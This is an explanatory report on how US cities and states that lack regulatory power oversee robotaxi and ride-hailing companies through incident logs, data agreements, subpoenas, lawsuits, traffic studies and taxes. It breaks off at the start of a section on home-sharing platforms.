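# How governments without regulatory authority oversee technology companies: incident logs, contracts, data agreements, lawsuits and public pressure

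## What preemption takes away and what it leaves

Under preemption, a higher government's law overrides a lower government's, or bars the lower government from legislating on a subject at all. In the United States, federal law can override state law, and a state can override its own cities, counties and school districts.

A city still has to deal with the effects of a technology it can no longer regulate. Its fire crews still find driverless cars blocking the road, and residents still call city hall about them. Officials of a preempted body (a city, county, school district or state that has lost power over a subject this way) therefore log complaints, ask companies for data, write conditions into contracts, sue, and criticize companies in public instead. These are informal levers, meaning ways to influence a company that don't require the power to license or regulate its activities or to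 fine it for them. American cities used them on ride-hailing and home-sharing companies in the 2010s. States used them on internet providers after federal regulators dropped the net neutrality rules, which had required providers to treat all traffic alike. The newer targets are artificial intelligence and robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers.

Nashville is a fair example of where such a city starts. Diana Alarcon, the head of its transportation department, learned from a newspaper that autonomous vehicles (AVs) were coming and saw them on the road the next day, according to Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed*. Tennessee lawmakers had already barred the city from regulating the cars. About all it could still do was license them, as it does cabs.

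### Kinds of preemption

Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for Congress, describes the forms courts recognize: express preemption and two implied kinds, field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption is the simplest kind, in which Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, for instance, forbids states to enforce vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones, so a state cannot require stricter brakes than the federal standard does.

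Courts can find field preemption without an express preemption clause when federal regulation is so dense, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. The Supreme Court treated aircraft noise as such a field in 1973, when it struck down a night curfew on jet takeoffs in Burbank, California. A local rule within a preempted field is invalid even if it agrees with federal policy.

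Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or where the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held that the suit was preempted because a verdict for the driver would defeat that choice.

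*Geier* also shows how hard it can be to tell what a preemption law leaves standing. The vehicle safety act has a savings clause, a provision that protects some state law from preemption. This one preserves lawsuits under common law, the judge-made law that injured people sue under. The Court agreed that the clause put the driver's suit outside the express ban, but blocked the suit anyway as an obstacle to federal objectives. Two years later, in a case about boats, the Court allowed the suit. The boat safety act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation," and the justices read those words as covering statutes and rules but not lawsuits. As Adkins and colleagues describe it, the law on savings clauses depends on the exact wording of each statute. The Court's general presumption against preempting traditional state powers offers limited protection, since the justices have applied it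 inconsistently.

States can override their cities more easily, because a city generally holds only the powers its state gives it. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* forbids cities and other political subdivisions from imposing any "franchise or other regulation" on the operation of driverless cars. This is express preemption in nearly its broadest form. A legislature can also preempt local rules more narrowly. The same code's section on drivers' phone use displaces only inconsistent local rules and allows a city to ban phone use while driving throughout its territory.

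Texas has also tried field preemption against its cities. The Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023, nicknamed "Death Star," covers eight broad areas, including business and commerce. Houston's late mayor Sylvester Turner said cities could pass no ordinance in those areas without the state's explicit permission (quoted in The Texas Tribune, 2025). A county judge ruled the act unconstitutional in August 2023, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in July 2025 without deciding the constitutional question. The court dismissed the case because the cities lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, and confirmed that only private parties, not the state, enforce the act, according to The National Law Review's *Death Star Bill Survives Legal Challenge*. A Texas city may therefore not learn whether an ordinance is legal until someone sues over it.

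Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company serving a national market does not want a different rulebook in every town, and that a federal agency may know more about crash testing than a city council does. Will Carry of New York City's transportation department told Route Fifty that they had a point, and suggested that the federal government certify driverless cars as ready for the country's most difficult streets. Opponents answer that governments learn from local experiments and that voters can reach local officials. Stephanie Dock of the District of Columbia's transportation department said that when something goes wrong, "it's your city council member" whom people call. Much depends on whether the higher government regulates the companies itself after preempting local rules.

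### Three situations for cities

That question runs through a guide for city staff from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO). NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026) sorts cities into three situations:

- Fully preempted. The state clearly forbids local governments to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or operation. Florida and Texas are the examples.
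- State-led regulations. The state runs its own permit process, which supersedes local authority to run one. California is the example. There the Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) issues, restricts and suspends permits to operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid robotaxi service.
- Framework in progress. The state is interested but worried, and will probably set up a process that gives local governments some authority. Washington and Illinois are the examples.

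The sorting is useful, but some of it has already changed. By July 2026 driverless-car bills had failed in Washington and Illinois, along with Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon and Virginia, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were drafting ordinances instead. A city with a "framework in progress" may therefore not get one soon.

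Texas only partly fits its label, because its cities are as powerless as NACTO describes but the state has since begun to regulate driverless cars to some extent. The 2017 law barred both state agencies and cities from imposing rules on driverless cars, according to the text quoted on the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The department must approve any application that meets the listed requirements, and the authorization does not expire. To suspend it on safety grounds, the department must find that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company time to fix the fault. Holding up a fire engine might well not meet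 that test. Still, a Texas city now has a state office to send its evidence to, which it did not have in 2023.

### What a preempted body keeps

Preemption laws usually target rules about a particular activity, so a government can still carry on much of its ordinary business. NACTO advises cities to look for laws they can apply to robotaxis even where the state bars them from writing robotaxi rules.

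Enforcing traffic law is the most obvious power that preemption leaves to cities. Texas requires driverless cars to obey traffic law, and the code directs any citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds the state authorization. In Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023), Austin's spokesman said the city could enforce local traffic laws and treat the owner as the operator. But Rachel Castignoli, who dealt with the driverless-car companies on Austin's behalf, told a city commission that staff had no standard way to ticket a car with no driver, because the owners were typically in other states. Austin Monitor's *Downtown Commission explores ways to improve safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) reported her remarks.

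General consumer law usually survives too, since a ban on deceiving customers applies to a technology company as it does to a furniture shop. Governments also keep their budgets and land, and cities keep control over land use. Robotaxi fleets are mostly electric and need depots to charge in, so NACTO suggests that cities use depot approvals to get access to data. A public body can usually still go to court. It can also keep records, and its officials can talk. Axios' *Cruise suspends its Austin self-driving car tests* (2023) describes how the city's police, fire and ambulance services set up a working group to train for incidents with driverless cars, collect incident data and deal with the companies. Texas law did not prevent them from doing so. Francisca Stefan of Seattle's transportation department told Route Fifty that preemption "doesn't mean that we shouldn't be at the table."

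Out of these leftovers officials have made five informal levers.

- An incident log is a record of reported problems that a public body compiles itself, from residents, staff and emergency crews. Austin's, now a public dashboard, draws on other city departments and on 311, the city's non-emergency phone line.
- A data-sharing agreement is a company's negotiated promise to give a public body specified data. NACTO's minimum request covers the service area, the number of vehicles, miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and where trips begin and end.
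- Contract and property terms are conditions that a company must accept in order to sell to a government (procurement conditions) or to use its land. They have some legal shelter in the market participant doctrine, under which federal preemption usually does not reach a state or city that acts as an ordinary buyer or owner.
- Court action means suing the company, or suing the agency that gave the company its permission, under whatever law preemption has left in place.
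- Public pressure covers hearings, press statements and lobbying, along with direct requests to a company that it is free to refuse.

Incident logs and data agreements are closely tied, because a log provides counts, which are hard to interpret without exposure data (the miles, trips or uses over which the incidents occurred). In 2023 Spencer Schumacher, a member of Austin's Downtown Commission, asked for a comparison between the average robotaxi and drivers in general. He said that 78 people had died in collisions in the city that year, and that if driverless cars would lower that number even to 77 he would "hit that button right now." The city could not make the comparison because it did not have ready access to the hours the cars spent on its streets, and it got such data only when companies were willing to share it. The city was also unsure of the count, since federal data showed ten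 driverless-car crashes in Austin in 2023 and its own records showed five.

NACTO says companies are unlikely to hand the data over without a formal requirement. Public pressure has the same weakness, because a company can still choose what to share and whether to share it publicly. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sent nobody to an Austin meeting that followed an incident on March 1. The company told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered all questions about the event and had given a "detailed and confidential overview."

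### Grading the effect

Officials who use these levers tend to say they work, while companies tend to say they had already planned every concession. It helps to judge the levers on a common scale, and four grades cover most of the effects a lever can have.

At the lowest grade, the public body learns something it did not know and could not have demanded. At the second, a company changes its conduct, as when an operator keeps its cars out of a certain street. At the third, the authority that holds the power acts, as when a state agency suspends a permit. At the highest, a legislature or a court gives the preempted body its power back. The 2023 ruling against the "Death Star" act would have reached this grade if it had survived. The grades measure how much power has moved, which can differ from how much good a lever does. A small change in conduct that keeps an ambulance route clear may matter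 more to a city than a symbolic win in court.

Another question is whether the change would have happened anyway. Austin's dealings with Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, are a good test because at first sight the city got everything it could have wanted.

In the fall of 2023 Cruise had 150 cars in Austin and was the only company running driverless cars there. Residents had been calling 311 about near misses and blocked streets. Firefighters wrote in an internal reporting system that Cruise cars came within inches of their engines. On September 30 a stopped Cruise car blocked traffic for 20 minutes while a remote employee refused to let a uniformed fire crew move it, saying the company could not verify that they were firefighters. These details come from records that the radio station KUT obtained, as reported in Austin Monitor's *Records show first responders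 in Austin struggling to respond* (2023). On October 26 Cruise halted its driverless service in the city.

Cruise suspended its self-driving car operations nationwide on October 26, 2023. One of its cars had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, and the California DMV had suspended its driverless permits on October 24. The San Francisco City Attorney applauded the DMV's decision the same day in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Cruise said that it wanted to "earn public trust" and that no new on-road incident had prompted the national halt. The Texas Tribune's *Cruise suspends self-driving car operations in Austin, nationwide* (2023) pointed to a federal investigation of incidents involving pedestrians in San Francisco.

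Complaints from Austin may have slightly damaged the trust that Cruise wanted to regain, but without them the halt would almost certainly have come on the same date. Nashville is the closest thing to a control group. Cruise had planned to start there on the day California suspended the company, so Nashville had no driverless passenger service to complain about, and it got the same result as Austin. Austin should therefore get almost no credit for the halt.

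A smaller change seems more likely to be the city's doing, since it answered a local complaint at places the city had picked. Castignoli said that city staff had taken the driverless-car companies to trouble spots, such as a fire station and the streets around University of Texas football games, and had reviewed video from the cars with them. The companies then created an exclusion zone around emergencies. The evidence is thin, because it comes from the official who did the work and includes no measurement of whether the cars stayed away. The companies also had their own reasons to avoid getting stuck in a football crowd. Accounts of some other fixes were vaguer. After the trouble over moving stopped cars, Fire Battalion Chief Matthew Holmes told council members that Cruise had "supposedly fixed it."

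Credit is harder to assign when one government has to work through another. San Francisco's officials had raised problems with driverless cars in state hearings and filings for years, but in August 2023 the CPUC still let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers at any hour, anywhere in the city. Viktoriya Wise of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency told Route Fifty that after the October crash, state regulators seemed to take the same complaints more seriously. The crash clearly influenced them, but the order of events doesn't show whether they would have responded as strongly without the city's years of filings.

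## Ride-hailing, 2014–2020: data agreements, lawsuits and a city's own traffic counts

Ride-hailing companies use a phone app to match passengers with drivers who work in their own cars. Uber and Lyft, the two largest in the United States, started in San Francisco. The city decided how many taxis could operate there, but it never got that power over ride-hailing companies. In September 2013 the CPUC, the state commission that later licensed robotaxis, declared that Lyft, SideCar and UberX (Uber's service with drivers' own cars) were charter carriers under its jurisdiction. The CPUC (2013) announced a new legal category for them, the transportation network company or TNC. California was the first state to regulate the business, according to San Francisco Public Press. *On Ridesharing Competition and Accessibility* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites 2,026 taxi permits issued by San Francisco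 and an estimate by the city's treasurer that more than 45,000 people drove for Uber and Lyft there.

Texas cities kept their authority to regulate ride-hailing longer. In December 2015 Austin's council passed rules that included fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $10 million on a referendum to overturn them, as Pritchard (2017) reported in *House sets the table for Uber and Lyft's return to Austin*. In May 2016, 56 percent of voters voted to keep the rules, and both companies suspended service in the city.

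A year later, the Texas legislature gave the companies what the voters had refused. House Bill 100, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in May 2017, made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state," according to the legislature's bill analysis, though airports could still set some terms. The Texas Tribune reported that companies now had to get a state permit, pay $5,000 a year and run criminal background checks, but the state did not require fingerprints. According to Reason (2017), forty other states already regulated ride-hailing at some level.

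A city that licenses taxis can demand their trip records as a condition of the license. Cities without that power over Uber and Lyft often didn't know how many of the companies' cars were on their streets, and much of what they did in these years was aimed at finding out.

### Boston's data agreement

Boston got its data after Uber approached city officials in January 2015 and proposed a year-long partnership with quarterly reports, according to Metro's *Uber teams up with Boston for data sharing*. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's chief information officer, hoped for "a much clearer view of roadway performance." Uber had previously been reluctant to give regulators data, and Marcelo (2015) called the deal a turnaround in *Uber agrees to share passenger trip data with Boston*.

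For each trip, Uber promised to share the starting time, the distance in miles, the duration in seconds, and the ZIP Code Tabulation Areas where the trip began and ended. The Census Bureau draws these areas to approximate postal ZIP codes. There are roughly 32,000 of them, according to Engadget's *Uber strikes deal to share its data with city planners* (2015), so they average about 10,000 people each.

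The data was too coarse for most of what a transport planner does. A city could not use it to find out whether Uber drivers were stopping in a particular bus lane, or which block needed a loading zone. It would show, for example, that a car went from one district to another in eleven minutes, but not the street where it stopped or the route it took. For a trip that began and ended in the same area, it would not show even the direction.

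Uber's list also covered only trips, so it left out the driving between them. Uber and Lyft later commissioned a memo, *Estimated TNC Share of VMT in Six US Metropolitan Regions* (Balding, Whinery and colleagues, 2019), which used the companies' own mileage for September 2018. In the Boston region, drivers had no passenger for about 45 percent of the miles, while they waited for a request or headed to a pickup.

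Uber had a good reason for blurring the locations. An exact address and time can identify a passenger, and the company was already in trouble over "God View," an internal tool that let staff track customers. Uber's announcement quoted Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that ZIP-level records "can be just as useful for city planning purposes." That overstated their usefulness. Uber could have given the city hourly pickup totals for each block, which would have provided more location detail than ZIP codes without disclosing individual trips. In 2018 Uber and Lyft promised to give a data exchange called SharedStreets something much closer to this, counts of pickups and drop-offs at the curb.

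By June 2016 Boston.com had obtained emails between the city and Uber through a public records request, and they showed that the partnership was disappointing. Planetizen's *Boston-Uber Data Partnership Falling Short of Expectations* (2016) attributes this to the limits of the data and Uber's reluctance to cooperate. Boston had nothing to bargain with after the announcement. The state had not yet preempted the city's authority, since Massachusetts passed its statewide ride-hailing law only in August 2016. The agreement barely reaches the first grade of effect, information gained.

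### Lawsuits over safety claims and drivers' status

Fingerprints were also at issue in the first big suit that local officials brought in California. In December 2014 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles, George Gascón and Jackie Lacey, sued Uber for misleading its passengers. The CPUC regulated how Uber screened drivers, and the district attorneys had no say in it. But California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition cover every business, and they let a district attorney sue on behalf of the public and seek a penalty for each violation.

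Uber had advertised "the safest rides on the road," boasted about its background checks, and added a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" to UberX fares. The prosecutors objected that Uber ran applicants' names through commercial databases without taking fingerprints, so an applicant could pass by using someone else's identity. In 2015 they amended the complaint to cite 25 drivers with criminal records whom Uber's checks had missed, including a convicted murderer.

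Uber settled in April 2016, agreeing to drop the disputed safety claims and pay $10 million, plus another $15 million if it broke the terms over the next two years. This is the second grade, a change in company conduct, but the change was in its advertising. Uber kept hiring drivers without fingerprinting them, and the CPUC decided in 2017 not to require fingerprints. The prosecutors were also not solely responsible for the change, since two months before their settlement Uber had agreed to pay $28.5 million to end private class actions over the same fee and slogans.

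A second suit challenged the companies' treatment of drivers as independent contractors. California entitles employees, but generally not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay and reimbursement of expenses. Assembly Bill 5, a state law that took effect in January 2020, presumed that workers were employees unless the hiring company could pass a three-part test. It also allowed the attorney general and the city attorneys of the largest cities to ask a court to enforce it. In May 2020 the attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft.

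In August they won an order from a San Francisco judge requiring both companies to stop classifying their California drivers as contractors. The companies threatened to shut down in the state. An appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case, then upheld it on October 22. Twelve days later, Californians passed Proposition 22 with about 59 percent of the vote. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies had spent roughly $200 million sponsoring it.

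Proposition 22 makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the company meets certain conditions, such as letting them choose their own hours. In return, drivers get some benefits, including a pay floor of 120 percent of the minimum wage for the time they spend on a ride or delivery. The judge's order never took effect. Officials could still pursue claims for the years before the vote, but they could no longer make the companies treat their drivers as employees.

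Proposition 22 left the cities worse off than a loss in court would have, because they ended up with less authority than they had when they sued. It declares that the state occupies the field of app-based drivers' pay, scheduling and termination, which expressly preempts local rules on those subjects. The legislature can amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The suit had produced an order that would have changed the companies' conduct more than anything else in this period. Assembly Bill 5 and the suit may still deserve some credit for the measure's pay floor, since the pressure they created gave the companies strong reason to offer voters a compromise.

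### San Francisco's subpoenas and the CPUC's secrecy rule

San Francisco's city attorney had meanwhile tried to force the companies to hand over records. City law lets the office subpoena documents when it investigates possible violations of city or state law. On June 5, 2017, it sent identical subpoenas to Uber and Lyft. Among other records, it requested all the annual reports the companies had filed with the CPUC since 2013 and the raw data behind much of their content.

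The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *City and County of San Francisco v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2019) lists the grounds. The city's transportation agency had complained about illegal parking, congestion and safety hazards. Media reports described incentives for drivers to travel hundreds of miles before starting a shift in the city. In a police study, ride-hailing drivers accounted for nearly 65 percent of a group of traffic violations that included driving in bus and bike lanes and failing to yield to pedestrians.

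The police figure is hard to interpret without exposure data, such as ride-hailing's share of traffic. *TNCs Today* (2017), a report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), estimated that ride-hailing cars made 20 to 26 percent of peak-hour vehicle trips downtown and in the neighboring South of Market district. If police ticketed all drivers alike, ride-hailing drivers were far more likely than other drivers to break these rules. But a car that stops for passengers all day has more chances to block a bike lane than a commuter's car does, and officers may have been looking for Uber and Lyft cars.

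Lyft began supplying data in February 2018, under terms that kept it confidential. Uber refused to hand over its CPUC reports and appealed when a trial court ordered it to. It argued that the city had no authority to investigate because the CPUC regulated ride-hailing. It also said that if San Francisco could investigate, other cities would want the same powers, and companies would face a patchwork of local regulation.

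The appeals court rejected the argument in May 2019. A California court will enforce an administrative subpoena if it relates to an inquiry the agency may make, asks for reasonably relevant information and is not too indefinite. The city was investigating possible violations of laws on public nuisance, disability access and minimum pay, and the reports were relevant to all of them. On preemption, the judges held that Uber was objecting to regulations and lawsuits that did not yet exist, since San Francisco had only asked for documents. A city may investigate partly to learn whether it has jurisdiction.

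This ruling is useful to a preempted body because it separates the power to investigate from the power to regulate. The route is slow, though, with nearly two years between the subpoena and the decision. A protective order covered whatever confidential material the city obtained, so the subpoenas couldn't do much to inform public debate. They get the first grade. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Uber Subpoena Fight With San Francisco Goes Back to Trial Court* (2019), a separate subpoena from the city's treasurer, who wanted drivers' names to check for business licenses, went back to the trial court that year.

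The state was already collecting the data. Its 2013 rules required each company to report the date, time and ZIP code of every ride request. For accepted rides, companies had to add the pickup and drop-off ZIP codes, the miles traveled and the amount paid. The reports also covered crashes, drivers' hours, complaints about drugs and alcohol, and service to disabled passengers. But footnote 42 of the decision that set these rules let the companies file all of this confidentially, because the CPUC accepted their argument that publication might put young companies at an unfair disadvantage. When the SFCTA asked for trip information, the CPUC refused.

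Even the CPUC had trouble getting the reports. In January 2016 it found Rasier-CA, an Uber subsidiary, in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision. It also rejected the claim that the trip data were trade secrets, but the footnote stayed in place for another four years.

In March 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ended the confidentiality exception for ride-hailing companies' reports. San Francisco's city attorney, airport, county transportation authority (SFCTA) and municipal transportation agency (SFMTA) had pressed for this in a joint filing (2020). Los Angeles and several regional planning bodies also took part in the proceeding. Lyft claimed trade secrecy, while Uber warned of "monumental" privacy risks, as Swift (2020) reported in *California regulator, despite Uber privacy protests, ends confidentiality exception for ride-hailing companies*. The CPUC's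 *Decision on Data Confidentiality Issues Track 3* (2020) relied heavily on the lack of rivals that could match Uber and Lyft's market share. The commission therefore saw no factual support for the claim that publication would put them at an unfair disadvantage. From then on, a company that wanted to keep part of a report secret had to file a motion and prove its case.

This outcome fits the third grade, action by the authority that holds the power. San Francisco deserves some of the credit, because the commission's reasons included the public's interest in the reports, and the city had spent years explaining why it needed them. The value of the reports is harder to judge. The change applied only to future filings, and the companies fought over those too. SFCTA's *Major CPUC Decisions on Data Reporting and Confidentiality* lists a 2020 ruling that kept a few items secret, the CPUC's rejection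 of Lyft's appeal in May 2022, and a stay in Lyft's favor a month later. Disputes over the reports for 2021 to 2024 stayed open until a later decision closed the proceeding.

When the SFCTA was finally able to study the 2020 reports, it could not determine even the number of trips. Its 2023 study, *TNCs 2020*, attributed this to inconsistent and incomplete reporting by both companies. Lyft had reported 30 times as many assaults and harassments per trip as Uber, so the agency suspected that the companies were counting differently. The agency also counted 1.3 million driver-days that exceeded California's ten-hour driving limit, but could not confirm the violations because of gaps in the data the CPUC had requested. The city had worked for years to gain access to these reports, but the CPUC had apparently not made sure that they were complete.

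### Counting cars through the apps

By then San Francisco had its own numbers. SFCTA staff had asked Uber and Lyft for citywide trip data, then the CPUC, and all three had refused. The agency next turned to computer scientists at Northeastern University, who had worked out how to collect data through the companies' apps in an earlier study of Uber's pricing, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson).

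The method relied on the little cars that a passenger sees on the map when opening the app. Jiang and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. An open app sends the phone's location to the company's server every five seconds. The server replies with the positions of the eight nearest available cars, an ID for each car, the wait time and the current price multiplier.
2. The researchers wrote a program that sent the same messages from any location they chose. They covered San Francisco with simulated passengers, placed closely enough that neighbors saw many of the same cars and none slipped between them.
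3. They recorded the replies around the clock from November 12 to December 22, 2016.
4. A car disappears from the map when its driver accepts a ride, and an available car appears again after the drop-off. The researchers counted each disappearance as a ride.
5. They discarded cars that disappeared at the very edge of the area, since those had probably just driven out of it. The SFCTA also removed duplicates, such as drivers who had both apps open.

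The counts could be too high or too low. A car also vanishes when its driver logs off, so Jiang and colleagues treat their ride counts as upper bounds. But the SFCTA left out every trip that began or ended outside the city, including rides to San Francisco's airport, which is south of the city. Pickup locations were approximate, because a car vanishes where the driver accepts the request, a few minutes away from the passenger.

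Uber could also have fed the program false data, since it had an internal tool, known as greyballing, that showed fake cars to chosen users. The researchers tested for this in New York, where Uber and Lyft had given the city's taxi regulator real pickup locations in Manhattan for April to September 2014. They measured how closely their inferred pickups clustered around the real ones, then repeated the measurement on 2,000 random splits of the combined data. The original result didn't stand out from the random ones (p = 0.684 for Uber and 0.744 for Lyft). This was reassuring about pickup locations in Manhattan, but the test didn't check the total number of rides and couldn't rule out false data in San Francisco.

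The first comprehensive estimate of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco came from the SFCTA rather than the companies or their regulator. *TNCs Today*, which the SFCTA published in June 2017, estimated more than 170,000 vehicle trips within the city on a typical weekday. That was about 12 times the number of taxi trips and 15 percent of all vehicle trips inside the city.

Two years later the companies more or less confirmed the scale. The 2017 study's mileage, more than half a million miles a day, was about a tenth of all driving in the city. A memo by Balding and colleagues, based on Uber's and Lyft's own records, put the companies' share of driving in San Francisco County at 12.2 to 13.4 percent in September 2018, a range that reflects uncertainty about how many waiting drivers had both apps open. The memo's share was higher partly because it counted all miles within the county, including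 those on regional trips, and two more years of growth could explain much of the remaining difference. The memo led with much smaller figures for whole metropolitan regions, including 2.7 percent for the Bay Area. That figure is correct, but it is of little use to a planner in San Francisco because it includes distant suburbs.

The memo also suggests that the city may have underestimated empty driving. The 2017 study estimated that out-of-service travel made up about 20 percent of ride-hailing miles in the city. In the companies' data for the whole Bay Area, cars without passengers accounted for about 40 percent of miles. Drivers may well cover more empty miles in the suburbs, but the study's sampling method also missed cars on their way to a pickup, because they no longer appeared on the map.

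### How much of the congestion was ride-hailing?

Ride-hailing grew in San Francisco at the same time as almost everything else that fills streets. Between 2010 and 2016 the city gained about 70,000 residents and nearly 160,000 jobs. To find out how much of the extra traffic came from Uber and Lyft, the SFCTA worked with engineers at the University of Kentucky. The agency published its results in October 2018. The peer-reviewed version followed in May 2019: Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*

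The researchers compared traffic in 2010, when there was almost no ride-hailing, with traffic in 2016. They bought speed data for 1,450 stretches of road at five times of day from INRIX, a company that tracks traffic by GPS. To account for other causes of changes in traffic, they used the city's own travel model, which predicts traffic from population, jobs and the street and transit network. The model's settings dated from 2010 and included no ride-hailing, so running it with the 2016 population, jobs and streets gave an estimate of what traffic would have been without Uber and Lyft.

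The next problem was that delay doesn't rise in proportion to traffic. An extra car on an empty road slows nobody, while the same car on a packed road slows everyone behind it. The city's model describes this with a standard formula:

T = T₀ × (1 + α(V/C)^β)

T is the travel time, T₀ is the travel time on a free-flowing road, V is the volume of traffic, C is the road's capacity, and α and β are constants that modelers calibrate. Erhardt and colleagues solved the equation for V to convert each measured travel time into the volume of traffic that would have caused it. They could then use this "implied traffic" in an ordinary regression to analyze the change on each stretch of road between the two years.

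They first tried to explain the change with population, jobs and street changes alone. Implied traffic had grown 78 percent more than those causes predicted. Then they added the ride-hailing data for each road and time of day, which gave roughly this result:

change in implied traffic = 0.92 × background change + 0.69 × ride-hailing cars + effect of stops

The coefficient of 0.69 for ride-hailing cars means that each one on the road took about 0.31 of another car off it. Zero would have meant that they only replaced other cars, and one that every ride-hailing car was extra. The last term covers pickups and drop-offs, each of which disrupted the curb lane for about 145 seconds on major arterial roads and 79 seconds on minor ones. This is longer than the minute or so that a passenger needs to get in or out, because the queue behind takes time to clear.

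Finally, they set the ride-hailing terms to zero and recalculated the whole network. The key measure was hours of delay, the extra time vehicles spend on the road compared with free-flowing traffic.

| Typical weekday | Vehicle miles | Hours of delay | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.92 million | 64,900 | 24.0 mph |
| 2016 without ride-hailing (estimate) | 5.28 million | 79,400 | 22.9 mph |
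| 2016 with ride-hailing (model) | 5.56 million | 105,400 | 20.9 mph |

Delay rose by 62 percent with ride-hailing and would have risen by 22 percent without it. By subtraction, Uber and Lyft accounted for about 64 percent of the increase. The SFCTA's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018) gave a lower share, 51 percent, and attributed 47 percent of the added miles and 55 percent of the decline in speed to the companies. In a November 2018 presentation, the agency attributed 24 percent of the added delay to population growth, 23 percent to jobs and 2 percent to changes in the streets.

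The gap between 51 and 64 percent matters less than it appears to, because each cause's share of the congestion depends partly on how an analyst divides it. When several causes fill a road together, the analyst assigns the worst of the congestion to the cause added last. By either figure, ride-hailing is the largest single cause, and "about half" is the safer estimate to quote.

Uber and Lyft contested the study's method and conclusion. Uber's spokesman said in October 2018 that the study ignored a spike in tourism and the growth of freight deliveries, according to Government Technology's *County Study Blames Uber, Lyft for Much of SF's Congestion Woes*. Lyft said it was working to take cars off the road and fill more of their seats.

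Erhardt and colleagues argued convincingly that tourism was unlikely to explain the rise in congestion. Visitor numbers grew by 22 percent over the period, but visitors had made under 5 percent of trips within the city in 2010. The visitor growth that the model missed might add up to 1 percent more trips, many of them on foot, by transit or in an Uber. By comparison, ride-hailing accounted for 15 percent of vehicle trips.

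The researchers had a weaker case for ruling out deliveries as an alternative explanation. Their model allowed for trucks that come with more jobs, but not for a shift to online shopping, and they had no data on delivery vehicles to test whether that shift mattered. They could point out that any other cause would have to appear on the same roads at the same hours as Uber and Lyft. That makes deliveries a less likely explanation, though delivery vans also go where people and shops are dense. Evening traffic supports the researchers' case more strongly, because ride-hailing had a disproportionately large effect after 6:30 p.m., when one would expect fewer office deliveries.

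An earlier study by Li and colleagues had found the opposite, that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in American urban areas. But it recorded only the year Uber entered each metropolitan area, so it treated a city with a few drivers the same as one with tens of thousands. Erhardt and colleagues could see how many cars were on each road. Their study was connected to one side of the argument, since SFCTA staff co-wrote it and the travel model was the city's. They published their processed data so that others could check the work.

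On the yardstick, the counting and the congestion study earn the first grade more clearly than anything else San Francisco tried. The city wanted to know how many ride-hailing cars there were and what they did to traffic, and it found out in about two years without the consent of the companies or the state. The work required a research team with a rare skill, and it depended on the companies leaving their apps open to this kind of sampling. The data also covered only one period, and the SFCTA had no plans to collect more because the Northeastern team had to use its equipment in other cities.

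### The ride tax

The studies contributed to a dispute over taxing ride-hailing companies. Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor who also chaired the SFCTA's board, had threatened to ask voters to tax them. Government Technology reported that in 2018 he negotiated a milder tax, which Uber and Lyft accepted because they preferred it to his original proposal. The state legislature then passed Assembly Bill 1184, which authorized San Francisco to tax ride-hailing fares if voters agreed, and the governor signed it in September 2018.

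The SFCTA published its congestion study in October, after the companies had struck their deal and the state had passed its law, which limits how much the study can have contributed. The 2017 trip counts were already public and may have helped make the case, but the threat of a tax on the ballot, which the city could make without the power to regulate Uber, probably mattered more.

The study may have mattered more in the campaign. Peskin used it to argue for the tax, which he expected to raise about $30 million a year for transit and other transportation projects. The tax went to voters as Proposition D in November 2019 and cleared the required two-thirds by only about one percentage point, even though it faced no organized opposition. The widely reported finding that Uber and Lyft had caused half of the new congestion could have been decisive, as could almost anything else that helped the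 campaign.

The tax took effect in January 2020, at 3.25 percent of the fare for a private ride and 1.5 percent for a shared one. It adds about 49 cents to a $15 private ride, which raises money but is unlikely to persuade many people to take the bus. Its effect on traffic was hard to measure in the first year because the pandemic cut travel sharply within three months.

Assembly Bill 1184 came closest of these efforts to the fourth grade, the return of authority. The legislature gave San Francisco a power over ride-hailing to use at its discretion, but capped the rate and left the CPUC in charge of the companies' permits, the number of their cars and drivers' background checks.

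## Home-sharing platforms, 2015–2026: tax agreements, complaint records and shared data

Airbnb, founded in 2008, lets people rent out a room or a whole home for a few nights at a time. Cities initially had more power over this business than most had over ride-hailing, because zoning and housing law already governed what owners could do with their houses. The Arizona tourist towns of Sedona and Scottsdale banned rentals of fewer than 30 days.

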